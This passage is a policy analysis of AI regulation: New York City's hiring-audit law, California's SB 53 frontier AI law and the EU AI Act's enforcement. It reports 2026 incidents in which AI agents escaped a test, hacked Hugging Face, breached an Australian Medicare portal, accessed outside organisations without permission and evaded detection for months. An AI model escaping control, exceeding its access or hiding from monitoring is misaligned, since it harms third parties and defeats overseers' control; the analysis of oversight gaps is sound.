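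Wright and colleagues say that outsiders cannot know whether roughly 95% of the employers were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. Under the department's rules, software "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose one employer gives a software score and a recruiter's rating equal weight. The score does not outweigh the rating, so the law does not apply. A second employer that uses the same product but gives its score 60% of the weight needs an audit, though an applicant would see no difference between the two employers.

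Outsiders can count the employers that comply with the law but cannot tell which of the others are breaking it, a situation Wright and colleagues call *null compliance*. An employer that published nothing might have had no hiring software, or might have correctly decided that the law did not cover its software. It might also have never heard of the law, still been looking for an auditor, or paid for an audit and hidden the result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study had published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

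Some employers appear to have hidden bad results. The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Auditors sell these tests and may have an interest in making bias sound common, but their account would explain why so few of the published ratios were low.

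Hiding a bad result can also make financial sense. A rejected applicant's lawyer could use a low ratio on a public website as evidence. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. If an employer sees a 1% chance of paying that, the expected cost of staying silent is about $5,500, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more.

### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

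The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for a consultancy that advises employers on bias audits.

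The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), found one problem. The Comptroller's staff rechecked the same companies and found 17 possible violations, involving the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Nobody has proved these violations, and several may belong to one company. The 32 companies were the easiest to check because they had published audits, and the recheck did not cover employers that had published none.

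The department relied mostly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's general helpline. Most of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. A better helpline would have only partly solved this, because the city asks people who complain for the name and type of the tool, which a rejected applicant would normally learn from the employer's notice. Applicants who received no notice have the best grounds for complaint but are the least likely to know that a tool was used.

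In its reply, the department cited a lack of resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The point about non-compliance is weak, because employers that break the law by staying silent leave little evidence. The point about resources is more convincing. In June 2025 the department's commissioner had told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Yet the department had also made little use of the help available from the city's technology office.

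The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the technology office more often. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to look for unreported violations.

That refusal may end under Sam Levine, who became commissioner early in 2026 after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees, but the study does not change the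 duties in Local Law 144.

### Which repair would have changed most

Weak capacity explains part of the failure. When the Comptroller's staff rechecked the same 32 companies more closely, they found more problems. But hiring skilled reviewers to read published audits would not have led employers that published none to do so.

To find those employers, the department would have had to investigate without waiting for complaints. Wright and colleagues write that the law gave it no power to do so, but the Comptroller's report, as Timko and Schmidt summarise it, treats proactive enforcement as allowed but rarely used. WilmerHale adds that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, though in a discussion of consumer law. Lack of money and habit therefore probably held the department back more than lack of legal power. Even with a subpoena, an investigator would have to work out how much weight recruiters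 really gave to a score, which may not be recorded.

New York's law combines two separate faults: it covers very few tools, and it lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs are covered. Even a law with narrow scope could make every employer declare what it uses, so that an agency could check who was exempt. Widening the scope to every tool would not fix the second fault if each employer could still decide in private whether it had one. Letting regulated parties judge whether a rule applies to them is common and often harmless. Taxpayers do it too, but they file a return that an inspector can question, whereas a New York employer that decides its tool is exempt files nothing.

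Wright and colleagues propose that the law should cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would probably have made more difference than any other single change to the law. It would cover more systems, and coverage would no longer depend on how much weight the employer gives the result. That judgement makes it hard to tell whether an employer that publishes no audit is breaking the law. To prove a breach, the department would need to show only that the employer used the product without an audit, which it could establish from the vendor's records. A larger budget or higher fines would then be more useful, because the department would have something definite to investigate.

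The change would require employers that barely look at a score to pay for audits, and employers with bad results would still have a reason to hide them. It might also have been politically infeasible. The department revised its definition "to ensure greater focus" after comments from employers, software developers, law firms and advocacy groups. If pressure from business produced the narrow definition, it could also have blocked a wider one.

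Perhaps few employers used covered tools, in which case the low number of audits would not be a failure. Surveys suggest that AI in hiring is widespread and growing, but Wright and colleagues found no reliable figure for how many employers use these tools. The department's new resources offer a partial test of whether capacity was the main problem. If it was, published audits and penalties should increase noticeably even though the definition stays the same.

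### Whether full compliance would have reduced discrimination

Even if every employer had complied, the effect on discrimination would be uncertain, because the law does not require employers to act on a bad audit result. It relies on other people to react to what employers publish.

The audits are supposed to help job applicants avoid employers with biased tools. The Cornell students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often still failed to find the documents, and none of the audits they found explained enough to guide a decision. Even an applicant who understood an impact ratio of 0.75 would not know whether the employer's human recruiters were any fairer, because the law does not require anyone to measure the recruiters' fairness.

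If every employer published honest results, lawyers and anti-discrimination agencies could use low ratios to decide which employers to investigate, and fear of investigation might push employers and vendors to fix their tools. But the rules let employers that use the same product share an audit based on pooled data. If one employer supplies 200 of 10,000 records, its applicants could do much worse than the average without visibly changing the published ratio.

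Some employers may also stop using the software. One told the researchers that it had done so for its New York jobs to comply. This removes any bias from the tool, but the people who then make the decisions may discriminate more or less than the software did. Wright and colleagues suggest a legal minimum for the impact ratio, even an arbitrary one, and comparable figures for human decisions. The minimum would force employers to act on the worst results, and the figures for human decisions would show whether replacing a tool had helped the applicants it used to reject.

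## California's frontier AI law and the AI incidents of 2026

California's law on frontier AI applies to a handful of companies that most people in the field could name, unlike New York City's law, which applies to a large number of employers that nobody can identify. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Half a year later, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped a test and hacked another company, and the state concluded that the law did not require a report.

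### What SB 53 requires

A company is a *frontier developer* if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It is a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties in the law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) apply to large frontier developers.

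A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights, and how it manages models it uses only internally. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading human control.

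Under SB 53, a company decides what its framework promises. It can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic had written its promise to pause into such a framework, the law would not have stopped the company from dropping it. But the state can fine a company for breaking its framework while the framework is in force, and nobody could fine a company for breaking the voluntary pledges. The duty to comply with a framework is a larger change than the duty to publish one. The legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks, which makes the duty to publish what treaty scholars call shallow.

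Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part. They must send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

Frontier developers of any size must report a *critical safety incident* to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the office will send the legislature an anonymised summary each year.

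Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and go up to $1 million per violation. Even for the smallest of these developers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Under New York City's hiring law, an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for two years could in theory owe slightly more than $1 million.

A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train the world's most capable model and face no fine under SB 53 for hiding an incident. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto had warned of this kind of problem. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group said that thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees, might miss key players, and that training compute might be the most attractive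 option.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. But these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed the group. An engineer on another team who saw an agent leave its test environment would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations. If the company had no duty to report the incident, there might be no violation for the engineer to report.

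AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with similar laws passed in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It was one of dozens of incidents in which models left their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which Newsom signed in September, describes agents that worked alone and together to defeat their developers' security and hack other companies, in some cases undetected for months.

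The hack closely resembles the conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, since the models evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack. But a developer has to report an incident only if it fits one of four categories.

| Category of critical safety incident | The Hugging Face hack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury | No known injuries |
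| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No sign of harm on that scale |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injuries |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

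*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the hack below the reporting threshold. That seems right for the first three categories. Only the fourth might have required OpenAI to report the hack, because it doesn't require actual harm. But the fourth category involves deception, and a model can escape by exploiting a flaw in its test environment without deceiving anybody. It is also unclear which tests are exempt. A test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception, but a developer could argue that any such test encourages the model to get around controls.

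The developer is also the first to judge whether an event shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it decides the event doesn't, it files nothing, just as a New York employer files nothing after deciding that its hiring software is exempt.

The requirement of harm was a deliberate choice. A September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly lists a late change to the bill that limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. The gap in scope may therefore have the same origin as the narrow definition in New York City, where the agency revised its rules after businesses commented on them.

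California could have used stricter wording. SB 1047 would have required developers to report when a model did something no user had asked for, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe. The RAISE Act had similar wording when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. Under either of the earlier texts, OpenAI would probably have had to report the hack. Wiener told Pho that Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower law. He has a good case, although SB 1047 would have applied only if OpenAI's models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of over $100 million.

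Defenders of SB 53 argue that in 2025 nobody knew enough to write detailed rules. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law as a way to start with structured transparency and gather evidence for later regulation. AEI similarly considers mandatory transparency the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument for a transparency law, but it does little to justify how SB 53 defines an incident. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. A law meant to gather evidence should likewise require reports of a model that escaped and did little damage.

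A better argument for the narrow definition is that a broad one could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. Newsom's expert group had warned that the events to be reported are hard to define and that the government might lack the resources to monitor reports. The office could handle reports of a few dozen escapes a year, but a loosely worded duty would bring in reports of much more than escapes.

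Requiring a report would not have prevented the hack. SB 53 directs the Office of Emergency Services to review reports but gives it no power to make a company fix anything. The state also lost little by not requiring a report in this case, because OpenAI made the hack public itself, but the lack of a requirement matters more when a company would rather keep an incident quiet.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Perhaps the hack changed the company's view of its interests. OpenAI may also have expected stricter rules anyway and wanted to help write them, or wanted its competitors to have to report their incidents too.

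### What investigators can still obtain

In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the hack. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). If the hack was not a critical safety incident, OpenAI broke no rule by not reporting it. But it still had to follow its own safety framework, which must cover models that get around oversight during internal use. It also had to send the state summaries of those risks and could not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

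The attorney general can use a subpoena to help check all of this against the company's records. When a developer removes trade secrets or security details from a published document, SB 53 requires it to keep the removed information for five years, so investigators can request it. The state can therefore get much better information after an incident than it receives beforehand.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the commission had been looking into possible violations of consumer protection law since the summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

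The commission is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which is not limited by a compute threshold or a list of incidents. But that power is meant to protect consumers, so it doesn't clearly cover a break-in at another company's website unless the developer had made false promises about its security. For a first violation, the commission usually obtains an order about future conduct and can fine the company only if it breaks the order. Still, Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed, so the investigation may influence companies even without a fine.

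Neither investigation replaces a duty to report, because officials have to know that something happened before they can demand documents about it.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

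The delay was at least two months and perhaps nearly four, much longer than the 15 days California allows. But SB 53 would not have helped Australia. A breach with minor effects is not a critical safety incident unless it falls into the category for deception. Even with a wider definition, OpenAI would have reported to an office in California. The law allows that office to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments or the owner of the system that the agent entered.

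The 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so it may not start for months if an agent can work undetected that long. If OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach late, the main problem was its own monitoring, and a shorter deadline would not have helped. If it noticed quickly and kept quiet, a duty to tell the Australians would have solved the problem. Starting the deadline at discovery even gives a careless developer a reason not to look hard for incidents, which is one argument for placing outsiders inside the company.

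If OpenAI had discovered the breach in June and been required to report it, California officials would have known by mid-July, around the time of the Hugging Face hack. They could have asked how the company was containing its agents, but they could not have ordered it to stop using them.

The most useful addition would probably be a requirement that developers notify the owner of any system their agents enter without permission. Data breach laws generally require the organisation whose data was exposed to give notice, but that organisation may not know about the breach, whereas the developer has the agent's logs. The duty would apply regardless of how much harm followed, so the owner could start repairing the damage while regulators were still deciding how serious it was.

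### How compute thresholds go out of date

SB 53's reporting duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic disclosed in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less. The law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward the threshold.

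Anthropic's figure seems to be equally broad. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes the later stages of training. If so, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under the law. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions and guessed that Anthropic's largest models were above the threshold.

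One model above the compute threshold makes Anthropic a frontier developer, but the law does not cover its models below the threshold. If a smaller Claude model escaped and killed someone, SB 53 would encourage but not require Anthropic to report it. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, and the law does not make clear whether the larger model's compute counts towards the smaller one's total.

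The threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that first required 10²⁶ operations requires, after t years,

10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

After one year this is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. After two years it is 10²⁶ / 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, which is less than 3% of the threshold. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the figure after two years would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵, or about 11% of the threshold.

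The sixfold estimate comes from general benchmarks, and progress on a particular dangerous skill could be faster or slower. The calculation also assumes that the threshold should track a fixed level of capability. California's legislature had a somewhat different aim, to cover the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A fixed compute threshold could do that if each new generation of leading models used more compute than the last. But some of the Claude models below the threshold set performance records, so the threshold has begun to miss models the legislature meant to cover.

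Lowering the threshold helps for a while. AB 1, a bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would reduce it to 10²⁵ operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With sixfold yearly gains, a tenfold reduction offsets about 15 months of progress. Legislators introduced AB 1 just over 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53, so the new threshold would roughly restore the capability level the old one marked in 2025. A year later it would be out of date by a factor of six. Each reduction also brings in smaller developers, although SB 53's revenue test exempts them from the heaviest duties.

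Another option is to measure the models more directly. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. A developer would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A law that relied on loss alone would miss dangerous skills acquired in that stage.

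Outsiders cannot easily check either number. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions by January 2027 and annually after that, and it has to consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify who is covered. Compute is hard for outsiders to verify, as the surprise at Anthropic's disclosure showed. The department's recommendations have no effect until the legislature acts on them. A simple improvement would be to require every sizeable developer to declare the training compute of each model it releases, including those below the threshold, so that the state could at least see which models the law doesn't cover.

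### Adding verification

The idea behind SB 53 is "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom's expert group wrote. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting this idea into practice. In it, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong policy, but waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to serious risks. They propose letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims.

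They want California to build up the organisations that can evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They think early decisions about which companies to cover, how much detail to demand in frameworks, and how to sort incident reports will shape the regime for years.

SB 53 can be criticised for relying far more on trust than on verification. A company's framework has to describe its approach to outside assessment, but the law does not require any outside assessment. The state receives summaries that companies write themselves. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent verification organisations, but his executive order gives officials until May 2027 to publish the criteria for them. Until then, the main check on a company's claims is an investigation by the attorney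 general after something has gone wrong.

California also has to compete for expertise with the companies it oversees. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie guide, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another is at Anthropic, and one of the guide's advisers is at OpenAI. The move to the state office strengthens it, because an office that mainly handles disasters needs someone who can judge an AI company's incident report.

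Other critics think gathering evidence takes too long. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, believes AI systems capable of improving themselves may be less than a year away. He supports AB 1, which would place outside evaluators inside the companies and strengthen enforcement. He also supports SB 27, a more drastic bill that would limit the share of compute developers may spend on AI research and could limit how fast capabilities advance. He says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he feared it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively. That fear still seems reasonable, since California has not yet approved its first independent verifier.

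Both bills build on recommendations that Newsom's administration released in November. Under these recommendations, the state would set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, widen incident reporting, and be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The shutdown idea revives part of the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, as Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) noted when Newsom first ordered a study of it. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

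A wider definition of an incident would close the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed, without a new institution. Evaluators inside the company would help more in cases like the Medicare breach, because they might notice an incident that the developer had missed or did not want to disclose. Their usefulness depends on how much they can see and whom they are allowed to tell.

Congress could pre-empt state AI laws, including California's, by replacing or forbidding them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although only Congress or the courts can override them. Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules, and that threats to national security are a federal matter.

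The complaint about fifty sets of rules is weak for frontier AI, since only three states have such laws and the other two resemble California's. SB 53 also blocks cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, and it lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. The security argument is stronger. Federal agencies have classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that no state office can match, and a good federal law would probably work better than SB 53, but Congress has not passed one. If Congress pre-empted the state laws without replacing them, developers would no longer be legally required to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Only general laws and the White House agreement, which has no penalties, would remain.

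## The EU AI Act's powers and the capacity to use them

The European Union's AI Act already grants several of the powers that California's governor proposed in November 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand a developer's documents, test its models and order a model off the market. Much of the criticism of the Act therefore concerns the people and institutions needed to use these powers.

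The Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The AI Office, part of the Commission, is responsible for its rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. National authorities are mainly responsible for its rules on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The AI Office began enforcing the model rules on 2 August 2026. Less than a week earlier, a law postponing the high-risk rules by a year or more had come into force.

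### From a request for documents to a fine

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can change that figure without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months.

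These duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate companies, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now do so in several steps.

The European Commission can start by asking developers for the documentation they have to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance (*Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act). The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for a misleading answer. Before the Commission sends a request, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the company.

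If the answers are insufficient to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate large-scale risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. In both cases it must first consult a board of member state representatives. It can ask for access through an API, which lets outside software use the model, or for deeper access that includes source code, and it can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. The Commission adopted the detailed procedure on 20 July 2026, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026), less than two weeks before its powers began.

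*Article 93* then allows the Commission to require a developer to meet its documentation and copyright duties, reduce a large-scale risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". An office without the staff to run an evaluation therefore cannot demand this, though the Commission can make binding any commitments the developer offers. A recall would take a model off the European market but would not stop its use elsewhere or retrieve copies of published weights.

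Finally, under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a required measure. The fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

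The two maximums are equal at a turnover of €500 million, since 3% of that is €15 million. Even a laboratory with no revenue could face a fine of €15 million, whereas California could not fine it at all. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a maximum of more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The threat of such a large fine can make up for some weakness in detection, but the deterrent is weaker than the maximum suggests because fines must be proportionate and the Commission must first prove a breach.

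The AI Office has stronger investigative powers over some AI systems than over the models inside them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the digital omnibus on AI, lets the Office's officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. These powers cover systems such as a chatbot whose developer also made the underlying model, but not the model itself. Officials also could not enter premises outside the EU, such as a laboratory in California.

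### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The Act states model developers' duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, describes one detailed way to meet them. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is the best-known developer that refused to sign.

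Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories but must show by other means that it meets them. The digital omnibus notes that codes of practice have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory has obeyed the law, although companies may rely on a code the Commission has judged adequate.

In practice, companies that sign the Code face lighter scrutiny. As Christoph explains, the Commission promises in its guidelines to trust signatories more, while other companies can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. The Commission also considers a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

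This arrangement reduces the AI Office's work because the Office can check many companies against the same document. It is also risky because signing the Code doesn't reliably predict where problems will appear. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed it before their models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office took a very cooperative approach until August 2026, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Developers of the most advanced models also received questions about their safety duties.

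*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 companies received requests. Some dealt with the safety of advanced models, and others with copyright and transparency. The copyright and transparency requests went especially to companies that had stayed out of the earlier voluntary talks or had published no summary of their training content.

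Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's new rules on AI systems, a company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be accurate. Under Article 91, however, model developers must supply the requested information or risk a fine.

In September a Commission spokesman warned developers to get their models under control. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In October the Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of model use. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. By early December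 the Commission had announced no fines or orders to restrict a model.

The requests came after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, both in the summer. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. It generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the OpenAI models had escaped from a test. If the exemption covers the hack, the missing condition is legal scope, which hiring more investigators would not provide.

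The exemption may matter less than it seems, for two reasons. First, one of the models was OpenAI's flagship, Sol, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the test came before release. Second, the AI Office doesn't have to prove that an incident broke the law before asking how a company secures and monitors the models it sells. The answers may reveal weaknesses that contributed to the hack.

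Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post, and he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint shows how little information was reaching Brussels. But the hack took place in July, before the office could demand documents or impose fines, so the office's later shortage of staff cannot explain why nobody in Brussels prevented the hack.

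### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The rules for high-risk systems need more preparation than the rules for models because they cover far more companies and products. They depend on *harmonised standards*, technical documents that turn legal requirements, such as adequate accuracy, into something an engineer can test; *assessment bodies*, which check certain products before sale; and *national authorities*, which approve the assessment bodies, investigate complaints and penalise breaches. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

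A delay in any of these holds up the others. An assessment body cannot start until a national authority has approved it, and without standards it has to decide for itself what counts as adequate. A manufacturer may then design a product to meet one reading of the law and find that the assessor uses another.

In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to finish the main standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point for enforcement, although the deadline was August 2025. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news story, takes this figure from a European Parliament briefing. The figure counts only notifications, so some of the other 19 countries may have had authorities that were partly ready.

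The digital omnibus gives these delays as the reason for postponing the rules. It does not give the number of finished standards or approved assessment bodies, so the extent of the delays is unclear from its text. The table lists the main dates.

| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
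| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

There is a good case for the delay. Where the law requires an outside assessment and no approved assessor exists, a manufacturer cannot legally sell even a safe product. Without standards, each company has to work out what the law requires, which is hardest for small firms that cannot afford specialist lawyers. Authorities in 27 countries might also interpret the same requirement differently. If the rules had applied on time, companies would have faced these problems while many countries had nobody ready to enforce the rules, so the public might have gained little protection.

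The case for delay is weaker for some systems than for others. Among the high-risk uses that the rules were due to cover from 2026, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need assessment by an outside body. Companies that make hiring or credit-scoring software assess their own systems, so the shortage of assessors was no reason to delay the rules for them. The EU could have kept the original date for simpler duties, such as documenting these systems, and postponed only the requirements that needed standards.

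The delay will also have effects after 2027, because a high-risk system that is on the market before the rules start does not have to comply unless its design later changes significantly. If a company launches a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers for years. The extra 16 months therefore increase the number of exempt systems. Frequent software updates may reduce that number, depending on which changes authorities consider significant. Companies that supply high-risk systems to public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

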